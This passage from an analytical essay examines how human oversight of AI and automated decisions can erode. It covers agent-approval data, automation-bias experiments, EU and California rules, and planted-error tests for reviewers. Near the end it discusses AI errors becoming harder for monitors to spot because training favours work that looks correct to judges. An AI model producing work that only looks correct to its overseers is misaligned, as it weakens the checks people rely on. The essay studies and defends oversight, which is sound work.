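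The approval and interruption rates are not enough to choose between these readings, because neither measures how many harmful actions got through. Whether experienced users' supervision improved or eroded depends on whether they stopped more or fewer of those actions than newcomers did. Anthropic's data on other companies' agents are slightly concerning. Humans were involved in some way in 87 per cent of the simplest actions but only 67 per cent of the most complex, such as writing a compiler, and both figures are upper limits because Claude tended to identify human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people may supervise least closely where mistakes are hardest to spot. However, Anthropic judged only 0.8 per cent of all the actions irreversible.

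### People who like to defer

Programmers can usually test the code by running it, but the users in *Who's in Charge?* were more often asking about their own lives, where no comparable test exists. The study, two of whose four authors were at Anthropic, used automated ratings of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, so nobody read the transcripts. The ratings covered three dangers: that users would come away with false beliefs, let the AI system make their moral judgements, or leave it to take decisions that ought to reflect their own values.

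They measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did next. Severe cases were uncommon. The most frequent, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though the rates were much higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent Claude's text almost unchanged. A few later regretted the messages, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

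More surprisingly, users who left feedback gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm. Nevada therefore could not use referees' satisfaction with the tool to find out whether they are losing authority. Such conversations also became more common in the feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the users who leave feedback may have changed over that time, and the study does not settle on a cause.

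*Who's in Charge?* does not treat the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself. Its example is a traveller who can no longer navigate by the stars but has lost no power, because satellite navigation still gets her where she wants to go. This is a reasonable way to judge a single conversation, but for an office that has to keep working, it leaves out what happens when the AI system fails.

### When less involvement gives better results

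The traveller example also illustrates the main objection to measuring authority at all, which is that delegation may improve results, whereas Meadows' trap concerns results that get worse. If satellite navigation is more accurate than the stars, nobody needs a remedy for the decline of celestial navigation. Similarly, an office may involve its referees less each year simply because it has noticed that its tool is good.

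A small calculation shows how strong this objection is. Suppose the tool gets 10 per cent of its drafts wrong, and a referee catches half of the wrong drafts but spoils 2 per cent of the correct ones. In 1,000 cases, the tool alone would make 100 errors. The referee would leave 50 of those and add 18, for a total of 68, so she is worth having.

Now suppose a better tool gets only 1 per cent of cases wrong, or 10 in 1,000. The same referee catches 5 of those errors and adds about 20, which brings the total to 25. Her skill hasn't changed, but claimants would be better off without her review. In general, if she catches a share *h* of the wrong drafts and spoils a share *f* of the correct ones, her review reduces errors only while the tool's error rate is above *f*/(*h* + *f*), here about 3.8 per cent. A law that required her to review every case would reduce errors at first, but increase them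 once the tool's error rate fell below that threshold.

Anthropic has some evidence that this happens in practice. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The company later made "auto mode" the default for many customers, replacing most of their approvals with automated checks. It reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and that business users who adopted it completed about 25 per cent more code changes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the constraint on Anthropic's work.

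Anthropic sells these tools, and the customers who adopted auto mode may already have been more productive. But the results are plausible for software, where people can test a program before they release it. Anthropic notes that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking a result can take considerable effort. It argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. That position suits its business, but the referee who spoils good drafts is a fair example of the problem it has in mind.

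One reply is that someone has to know the tool's error rate before deciding that the referee is unnecessary, and that rate can change with a new benefit law or software version. A programmer can learn about errors from failed tests, but an appeals office learns about them mainly from people who can judge a ruling on its merits. If the office stops employing such people because the tool has been accurate, it will have trouble finding out whether the tool is still accurate.

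Authority also works like insurance. Suppose an office spends £200,000 a year on keeping its staff able to work without the tool. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance that the tool fails badly or the supplier withdraws it. An unprepared office would then lose £10 million and a prepared one £2 million. The expected saving is £400,000 a year, twice the cost. Yet there is about a 60 per cent chance that nothing goes wrong in ten years, and the training looks like waste at each annual budget. An office that judges the spending by recent experience will probably cut it. That office is using a floating standard, and this can happen while its everyday results are improving.

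Keeping people ready to take work back from AI agents can take more effort than it is worth. No company could hire enough people to replace 30,000 agents, and staff doing the same work by hand would be far too slow. To take the work back, a company would have to stop the agents safely and carry on with less. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that close supervision will fail once AI systems work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. If so, the ability to stop the systems is worth more to people than a nominal right to approve each step.

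Accountability does not depend on the error rate in the same way. A claimant who loses an appeal needs someone who can explain the ruling and change it if it is wrong. Even if a tool is right 99 times in 100, the claimant it gets wrong still needs someone in the office who can correct the mistake. But accountability is a poor argument for routine signatures, because a referee who signs rulings she has no time to judge takes the blame for decisions that someone else made, or that no person made.

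Both arguments support having people who can step in, but not having them handle every case. An office could keep its referees in practice by giving them one case in twenty without a draft, and let any claimant ask for a full human decision. The objection therefore rules out a standard that sets how much people must do, but not one that sets what they must be able to do.

### What can count as performance

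A measure begs the question if its score rises whenever people do more. The share of decisions, Anthropic's index, the approval rate and the interruption rate all have this fault. These measures are still worth publishing, because a laboratory where AI leads a quarter of the work depends more on its remaining checks than one where AI leads a hundredth. But officials have no good reason to treat a fall in the human share as bad performance, and a best-performance standard based on that share would reward the office that used its AI tools least.

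The total number of errors in the final rulings avoids that fault, since both sides of the argument want fewer. But it measures the service, and a better tool could lower it even if the referees stopped reading. The office also needs to know what its referees contribute. Subtracting the errors they add from the errors they remove is misleading, because the result depends on the tool. In the calculation above, the same referee removed a net 32 errors with the weaker tool and added a net 15 with the better one.

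Her two rates, the share of wrong drafts she catches and the share of correct drafts she spoils, are a fairer test because they do not automatically change when the tool makes fewer errors. They need to be measured together, since a referee could catch every wrong draft by rejecting every draft. A better tool's remaining errors are likely to be harder to see, so an office that compares one year with another should use test cases of the same difficulty.

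Catching an error does little good if the office ignores it, so the office should also record how often a referee's objection changes the ruling. A high rate is good only if most of the objections are sound, and someone outside the office would have to judge that from a sample.

The office can measure its ability to take the work back against what it already owes claimants, which is a decision within a certain time and of a certain quality. This measure does not assume that people should normally do the work. A standard could require that when the tool is switched off without notice, staff still decide urgent cases on time and return to the full caseload within, say, a month, with no more errors than usual. An office that lets its tool decide nine cases in ten could pass if it has kept enough people who know how to decide those cases. A company with thousands of agents could measure how quickly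 people can stop them and what essential work can continue.

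## Fixed minimums for human authority

Lawmakers have already set minimum standards for human authority, but most of these specify who must take part in a decision and include little about what that person must be able to do. The weakest rules require only that a person be present. The EU's data protection law, for example, restricts decisions based *solely* on automated processing. Stricter rules require the person to be competent and informed, or to have evidence independent of the machine, and a few forbid delegating the decision at all.

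All of these rules are open to the signature problem, in which a reviewer approves whatever the machine proposes and still satisfies the rule. How well a rule guards against this depends on seemingly minor details of its wording.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants or assesses claims for public benefits. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains that these systems must be designed so that people can oversee how they work. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the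 necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Together, the two articles cover most of what Sterz and colleagues think a reviewer needs. "Support" might include time, but neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload, and neither requires reviewers to use their powers. A referee who has finished the training and knows how to override the system has every ability on the list, even if she approves 200 drafts a day unread. Article 14 does require that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a court might decide that nobody can do that at two minutes a draft. The EU has postponed these duties, so the question may not come up for some time.

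One paragraph of Article 14 is stricter. When a system identifies someone remotely, for instance by matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each person would miss 30 of every 100 false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9. But they look at the same image, probably with the machine's match beside it, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If the second person always repeats the first one's judgement, the pair still misses 30. EU or national law can also waive the requirement for police, border and asylum authorities, the most likely users of the technology, where it would be disproportionate.

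### California's automated decision-making regulations

California's privacy regulations use a similar test of competence, but to exempt businesses from the rules. The regulations give people rights to notice and other protections when a business uses technology to replace human decision-making in significant matters such as loans. If a human was involved, the technology has not replaced human decision-making, so the protections do not apply. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describes this as a carve-out.

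The definition of involvement is fairly demanding. In the wording that Syrenis, a privacy software company, reproduces, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

On paper, this rule handles the signature problem better than Article 14 does, because a reviewer who only signs has not analysed anything and does not count. But the business is the first to judge whether its reviewer qualifies. If a lender declares that its staff analyse every refusal, it sends applicants no notice. They then have no reason to suspect that software refused them, so the regulator receives no complaints. The carve-out gives a business good reason to appoint a reviewer, but equally good reason to spend little on one.

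Mondaq's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* advises businesses that human oversight must be substantive and documented. Documentation helps only if it records something that a reviewer who approved decisions without examining them could not produce, such as the time spent or the reasons in the reviewer's own words. Much the same test applies to a person who hears an appeal against an automated decision. The rule is easier to enforce for appeals, because someone who appeals at least knows that a machine made the decision.

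The state privacy agency's March 2024 draft of the regulations (CPPA, 2024) also covered output that a person used as "a key factor" in a decision. A business that had software write decisions for staff to approve would probably have been covered, however carefully the staff read them. The final version leaves such a business out if its reviewers meet the test. Some commenters still found the narrower definition too broad, according to the agency's replies in *FSOR Appendix B*.

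### California's SB 947

SB 947 concerns the evidence for a decision more than the qualities of the reviewer. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called it the first such law in the United States.

*SB 947* (2026), the text of which is available on GovBuddy, bars an employer from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. It may not use output that nobody can corroborate, or that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. This last provision is the best in the act, because a reviewer who finds no support for the system's conclusion has to reject it, even if she can't show that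 it is wrong.

The weak point is what counts as corroboration. The human may use either other information, such as personnel files or witness interviews, or the data that went into the machine's output. Press accounts have tended to leave out the second option. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reported that humans must provide their own evidence, and PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reported that a manager must back up the machine's output with other evidence.

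How much this matters depends on whether the machine misjudged correct data or relied on faulty data. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes cameras in delivery vans that penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. A manager could clear the driver just by watching the same footage. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) mentions a Californian software developer whose employer's system dismissed him because of an error in its data. It shut him out of his office and workstation, and he lost three weeks' pay before someone sorted it out. A manager who checked that dismissal against the same faulty data would have missed the error.

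The reviewer's duty changed several times before the act was signed. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025. That bill would have covered independent contractors, required employers to warn workers before using such systems, and stopped employers from relying mainly on customer ratings (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). In his veto message, he objected to notices about "even the most innocuous tools" and to the limit on ratings, but not to human review. The duty was strongest in the April 2026 version, according to an analysis also called *SB 947*.

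| Version | When the duty applied | What the reviewer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 7, vetoed October 2025 | Employer relied primarily on the output | Review the output and compile other relevant information, "if any" |
| SB 947, April 2026 | Output assisted the decision | Investigate independently and compile supporting information |
| SB 947, early June 2026 | Employer relied primarily on the output | Investigate independently and compile supporting information |
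| SB 947, as signed | Employer relies primarily on the output | Corroborate the decision from the machine's data or other information |

The signed act is clearly weaker than the April version. It is harder to say whether the act is weaker than SB 7, which required the reviewer to look for other information but did not prohibit the employer from acting on output that nobody could confirm.

Legislators also dropped the June version's ban on employers predicting workers' behaviour to make employment decisions. The successive digests on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that workers lost the right to sue under the act, that "employee" replaced "worker", and that a description of the worker's data replaced a copy of it. A dismissed developer given only a description of his record might miss an error that he might have found himself in a copy.

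Employees now depend on the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to enforce the act. In those proceedings, once someone has shown that the employer used a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This is a strong provision because the employer has the records. But the employer has to tell the employee about the system only if it primarily relied on the system, and the act does not define "primarily". An employee whose manager calls the score one factor among several may never learn that there is a case to bring.

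A manager who signs a dismissal without looking at anything breaks the law, but one who opens the machine's report, sees that the figures support the dismissal and signs it may well have complied. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had warned of significant compliance burdens and argued that the bill would discourage tools that could reduce bias. A quick look at the figures is a modest burden. Cautious employers may do more, since lawyers are telling them to. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) recommends trained reviewers and a record of each review.

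SB 947 covers employers, not the public offices that decide people's claims. A separate bill, SB 1248, was closer to Nevada's situation. It would have barred California agencies from denying someone a service solely because of a system's output and required them to verify that the output was accurate.

### Decisions that nobody may delegate

Some rules reserve judgement for people. Another Californian measure, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, though AI may still advise, according to PYMNTS. In principle this is the firmest kind of rule, but in practice the signature problem starts at the line between advising and replacing. A doctor who always takes the AI's advice has let it replace her judgement, even though no one delegated anything.

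The best-known commitments of this kind concern nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made a similar joint commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these commitments is a treaty, and outsiders can't inspect a country's nuclear command system to verify compliance.

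The word "informing" makes the American text broader than the statement by Biden and Xi. Suppose software detects an attack, estimates its size and draws up the options, and a president has a few minutes to choose one. The president would make the decision, as the 2024 statement requires, but with no way to tell whether the attack was real. The broader wording puts people earlier in the process, where they are more likely to notice an error, although a person "in the loop" could still pass the warning on without checking it.

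On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed them. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellite alarm. Petrov had formal authority because someone had to be on duty, but he could use it only because he had a second source of evidence and his own idea of what an attack would look like. One night proves little about duty officers in general, and Petrov himself thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Still, the case is a good argument for a fixed minimum that requires independent evidence as well as an officer on duty.

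### How well people review machines

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is the best-known critique of such rules. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded from research on human judgement that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. He thinks the policies can also do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed tool by pointing to the person who checks it. He would require the agency to justify using the tool and give evidence that its form of oversight works, and then let the public have a say before the tool goes into use.

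Experiments give his pessimism considerable support. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. Expertise helped a great deal, so a rule requiring competent reviewers is worth having, but even the most experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong.

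Training in AI may not solve this either. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. All had completed at least 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 85 per cent, and those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases averaged 73 per cent. The trial had no group without advice, so its results don't show whether the second group would have done better alone. But they suggest that the kind of training certificate Article 26 might lead to is weak evidence that a reviewer will notice mistakes.

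Hiring may be worse, since there is often no right answer to check against. Wilson and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), had 528 people choose between job candidates, using simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them up to 90 per cent of the time. Professional recruiters might be more careful, since these volunteers had no job to fill and nobody to answer to.

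A reviewer's competence can also decline after she has passed a test of it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI for other patients. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. Other things changed over the same months, such as the number of procedures, so AI may not explain the whole fall. But a rule that tests reviewers only when they are appointed would miss any such decline.

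The experiments could underestimate or overestimate how well reviewers catch errors in practice. Volunteers have less reason to concentrate than someone whose signature can cost a claimant her income. On the other hand, the planted errors were common, affecting half the cases in the Pakistani trial, and people find it harder to stay alert for mistakes that turn up once in a hundred drafts. The results still suggest that review has some value. The experienced radiologists gave the right answer in nearly half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong, and an appeals office that corrected half of its wrong drafts would spare many people a wrongful refusal.

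Those radiologists had time to look, though. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of a program that matched diagnoses to approved tests. Cigna disputed the report and said the program was meant to speed up payment for routine procedures. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and doctors had signed these rejections.

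### Ten thousand decisions a month

The time a reviewer spends on each decision before signing it is easy to calculate. Suppose software drafts 10,000 decisions a month and a person must review each one. The last column assumes that a full-time reviewer has 120 hours a month for cases, after leave, training and meetings.

| Time per decision | Reviewing hours a month | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
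| 30 seconds | 83 | 0.7 |
| 5 minutes | 833 | 6.9 |
| 20 minutes | 3,333 | 27.8 |

All three offices could comply with a rule requiring a trained reviewer with the power to change the decision to consider every draft. One office would need 28 people to do this, while another would need only one person working some afternoons.

The same office can also move from the bottom row of the table towards the top. Suppose it starts with 20 minutes for each decision, its caseload grows by 10 per cent a year, and it loses 15 per cent of its reviewing hours each year because managers do not replace everyone who leaves.

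| | At the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a month | 10,000 | 16,100 | 25,900 |
| Reviewing hours a month | 3,333 | 1,479 | 656 |
| Time per decision | 20 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Decisions with a qualified reviewer's signature | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Nobody has amended or broken the rule, but in Barlas and Yasarcan's terms, the implicit goal has drifted from the announced one.

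Each year, the managers can say that review times are shorter because the tool has improved, and they might be right. If the software now marks the passages that matter in the file, a referee could learn as much in 5 minutes as she used to in 20. A seeded-error test could show whether she does, but a record of the hours she spent can't.

An office with too few reviewer hours also does not have to divide them evenly among cases. With 833 hours, it can check all 10,000 drafts for 5 minutes each or a quarter of them for 20. Suppose 500 drafts are wrong, and a reviewer catches a fifth of the errors in 5 minutes but four fifths in 20. Checking every draft quickly catches 100 errors. Checking a random quarter thoroughly also catches 100, and if the office can pick out a quarter in which errors are twice as common, it catches 200. A rule that a person must review every case would prohibit the option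 that protects claimants best. Under that option, however, 7,500 claimants get a ruling that no person has considered.

### What a minimum has to specify

None of these rules includes everything the evidence suggests a minimum needs. The following example applies that evidence to an appeals office, using illustrative figures.

The minimum must first define the decisions it covers in words that the office can't reinterpret. Terms like "primarily" and "human involvement" let the office decide too much for itself. "Every ruling that software drafted or scored" is clumsier but harder to evade. The minimum should also state which of those rulings need a full review and guarantee one to any claimant who asks.

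For those cases, the referee needs at least one source of evidence that the machine did not produce or select, such as the recording of the hearing. In some of them, she could write down her own conclusion before seeing the draft. That would also give the office a regular record of how often she and the machine disagree when neither has influenced the other.

Review time is best set as a limit on caseload, because referees could easily meet a minimum time on screen by leaving the file open. At 20 minutes a case, 18 full reviews make a six-hour day. The office could raise that limit only after showing that referees do equally well with less time per case. It would measure this by the two rates from the seeded-error test. Referees would have to catch at least a set share of the planted errors, say 80 per cent, and spoil no more than a set share of the sound drafts. Someone outside the office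 should plant the errors, count the results and repeat the test every year, since the colonoscopy results suggest that skill can fade within months.

The referee's power to reject a draft needs as much protection as her time. SB 947's default is worth copying because it would keep rulings she can't support from going out. Disagreeing should also take no more work than agreeing. If approval takes one click and a different ruling takes 40 minutes and a supervisor's permission, a referee with a full queue will approve drafts she would otherwise have changed.

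Finally, the minimum has to specify what happens when the office cannot meet it. The obvious answer is to limit the number of AI-drafted rulings to what the staff can properly review. Seven referees working 120 hours each per month could spend 20 minutes on each of 2,520 cases. If 5,000 cases needed a full review, about half would have to wait until the office hired more people. Delay hurts claimants, some of them badly, and a legislature might reasonably prefer a lower minimum to a long queue. But it would then have to lower the minimum openly, knowing the waiting times, instead of leaving the referees to read faster.

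## Benchmarks drawn from the best human oversight achieved

A fixed minimum needs a number, and the 80 per cent catch rate in the appeals office example was only an illustration. Meadows' other remedy is to base the number on the best past performance. If reviewers once caught 85 per cent of the errors in their drafts, that rate is achievable, at least with the caseload and software they had at the time.

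The benchmark should be the office's best rate of catching errors rather than its highest share of human-made decisions. That share was 100 per cent before the office bought its drafting tool, so the office would fall short the first time it delegated anything, however sensibly. An error-catching benchmark leaves it free to delegate, because reviewers can catch 85 per cent of the errors whether the tool drafts a tenth of the rulings or all of them. The office also has to record how many sound drafts its reviewers spoil.

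### Which best result to use

An office's own best period is usually the fairest comparison, because the law and the cases were much the same then. The Polish colonoscopy centres' detection rate of 28.4 per cent before they used AI is a benchmark of this kind. An office that starts measuring only after its reviewers are used to the tool may never learn what its best was.

The best comparable office can show that a higher level is possible, but only if both offices face the same test. If each office planted its own errors, the one with the easiest errors would get the best score. British airports avoid some of this problem by having outsiders prepare their screening tests. The contractor QinetiQ explains in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that it creates the test items and checks the resulting images for the regulator and the transport ministry.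 Even good tests can give an incomplete picture. GAO's *Aviation Security* warned that American results alone could not serve as a comprehensive measure of any airport or screener.

The best result under test conditions shows what rested reviewers can do with the whole file and no queue. It is too high for an everyday standard, but it helps to explain a poor result at work. If reviewers catch 74 per cent of errors at work and 88 per cent in the test, they still have the skill but lack the time to use it. If they catch 74 per cent in both, they probably need training or practice more than time.

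### Test images in airport screening

Airport screeners search X-ray images for weapons that hardly ever appear, and people are worse at finding things they rarely see. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts stored images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays of passengers' bags. The idea is older than airport security, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, connect it with a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

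The software typically adds an image to between 1 and 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added image. If it wasn't, her colleagues inspect the bag. The software also notifies her when she misses a test.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) prohibits any warning to airport security screeners that a test is coming, and requires an evaluation of each screener's performance every six months. At many airports, a screener whose hit rate (the share of test images she detects) falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass an image test before she resumes screening.

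The regulation also lets software clear simple bags without showing them to anyone, but not test images, so every test reaches a person. The hit rate therefore measures only the screeners and does not change when the software wrongly clears a dangerous bag. An office that let its tool release easy rulings unreviewed would need to check those rulings separately.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They analysed nearly 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Deciding to send a screener for retraining requires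 at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average.

The study also looked at covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher hit rates on the inserted images did better in these tests, so the images do measure a useful skill. But screeners found only 79 per cent of the covert items, lower than their hit rate on the inserted images.

One likely reason is that some test images look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 test images from their own airport. About a third contained a visible fault or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems appeared in 65 per cent of the images where the software had added a weapon to loose items in a tray, but in only 8 per cent of those where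 it had added one to a bag. A screener who learns to notice badly placed guns will score well without getting better at finding real ones.

At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate rose over the four years, but they could not tell whether screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images. As more screeners scored near the maximum, their scores became harder to distinguish, and the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90 per cent. This is good advice for a minimum standard, but with a benchmark based on the best past performance, harder images would lower the hit rate and make screeners appear to have got worse.

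The data also leave out false alarms, because the system couldn't separate a mistaken suspicion from a justified stop for an oversized bottle. A record from a quiet airport may be an unfair standard for a busy one, because workload affects hit rates. The Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study in which busy screeners' hit rate dropped by 2 per cent after ten minutes and then fell faster.

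### Manual flying in automated aircraft

Planted errors do not show whether people could still do the work themselves. Airlines have long had this worry about pilots, who mostly supervise automated systems and fly by hand for only a small part of each flight. *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon*, a study of pilots' errors, cites an analysis in which over 60 per cent of the accidents investigated involved manual handling errors. These errors often occurred as control passed from the automated system to the pilot.

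Casner, Geven and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as tracking their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the aircraft's position was "flat-out intellectual work".

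*Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about manual flying. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand, and accuracy differed significantly between groups with different levels of practice and training. The researchers blame automation, but they grouped pilots by rank and by short-haul or long-haul flying, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

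US rules require airline pilots to train in flying certain manoeuvres by hand, including stall recovery and take-off with a simulated engine failure. *Flightpath Management* (2022), non-binding guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, also asks airlines to encourage hand-flying on ordinary flights. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It also warns that pilots know many of the standard exercises so well that their results may not show their true skill. Its suggestions include a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the usual automated aids or help from air traffic control.

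A benefits office could do the equivalent by giving a reviewer a file without any AI output, unannounced, and asking her to decide the claim. She may still know how to fill in the ruling template but no longer be able to work out whether the claimant qualifies. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* similarly proposes that surgeons maintain their ability to work without AI and be tested on it periodically. Change may be slow, though. *Flight rules for clinical AI* notes that it took decades of accident investigations and advocacy before policymakers and aircraft makers accepted that safety required investment in people as well as technology.

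### A benefits office with 200 planted errors

Inserted test images and compulsory manual manoeuvres are established practice, but both set a minimum that isn't tied to the best result achieved. Applying such tests to AI-drafted benefit decisions, with a standard based on the best result on record, is a proposal, and the following figures are invented.

Each quarter, someone outside the office takes 200 closed cases from elsewhere, changes the names and prepares a complete draft ruling for each with one known error, such as using the wrong income limit or ignoring a doctor's letter. The outsider adds 200 drafts known to be sound and mixes all 400 into the reviewers' queue. When a reviewer finishes one, the system tells her it was a test and records whether she corrected the error or spoiled a sound draft. No real claimant receives a false ruling.

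Seven full-time reviewers who spend 20 minutes on each draft can review 7,560 drafts a quarter. The planted errors would make up about 2.6 per cent of these, close to the 2.9 per cent at the airport. All 400 tests would take about 5 per cent of the reviewers' time.

Over four quarters, the reviewers catch 78, 85, 81 and 74 per cent of the errors. If their true rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a spread this wide in only about one year in thirty. The rate has probably changed, but the three possible standards lead to very different responses.

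A standard set at the latest result showed the fall when it happened, because 74 per cent was below the previous quarter's 81. But that standard is now 74 per cent, so the reviewers pass if they catch 74 per cent again.

The best-ever standard is 85 per cent, which one lucky quarter could have produced. With 200 errors, the standard error of that result is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points. Subtracting about two standard errors gives a 95 per cent lower bound of about 80 per cent, or about 79 per cent after allowing for the choice of the best of four quarters. The table gives the chance of missing each standard in the next quarter.

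| Standard | If the true catch rate is 85% | If the true catch rate is 74% |
|---|---|---|
| 74, the latest result | Under 0.1% | 46% |
| 85, the best ever | 45% | Over 99.9% |
| 80, the lower bound of the best | 2% | 97% |

Reviewers who are as good as the record suggests would still miss the best-ever standard nearly half the time through bad luck. Under the latest-result standard, a team stuck at 74 per cent would fail roughly half the time, and each failure would lower the next target. The lower bound triggers action in the fourth quarter, when the team scores 74, but not in the third, when it scores 81. If the team later caught 90 per cent, the lower bound would rise to about 86.

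Even with only a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, a good team would more likely than not have at least one over ten years. After a single miss, the office should therefore look for a cause, such as shorter review times or a new version of the software. Two misses in a row are good grounds for limiting the number of AI-drafted rulings until results recover, since a team with a true rate of 85 per cent would hardly ever miss twice in a row.

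The results should be used to judge the office rather than individual reviewers, because each of the seven reviewers would see only about 29 planted errors a quarter. If reviewers' scores vary the way screeners' do, judging one reviewer with a reliability of 0.8 would take nearly two years.

The invented catch rates may also be optimistic. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44 per cent of the errors planted in the ratings and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. A real office's best result might be far below 80. Its record would then show what its reviewers can do now, but not whether that is good enough.

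### Errors that become harder to spot

Planted errors become less useful if the tool's real errors change. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives two reasons why reviewers may struggle to find errors in AI-generated research. AI systems are likely to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, and training on human feedback favours work that looks correct to human judges. An office that kept planting wrong dates could report a catch rate of 85 per cent while its reviewers missed most of the tool's real errors.

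Omissions may be especially hard to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71 and the worst 30. Together they found 93, and the other seven were all cases of missing information. Human experts showed some of the same weakness in *EduPanel*. They caught 51 per cent of the system's false positives but only 40 per cent of its false negatives, where it had overlooked something.

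The office can best address this by planting two kinds of error. Half could come from a secret set of constant difficulty. The other half could copy the current software's recent mistakes, which the office learns about from appeals or from people who decide the same cases without a draft. If reviewers still catch 84 per cent of the first half but only 62 per cent of the second, they have kept their skill, but the software's errors have become harder to see. Splitting the errors makes each result less precise, since a result based on 100 errors has a margin of about 7 points instead of 5.

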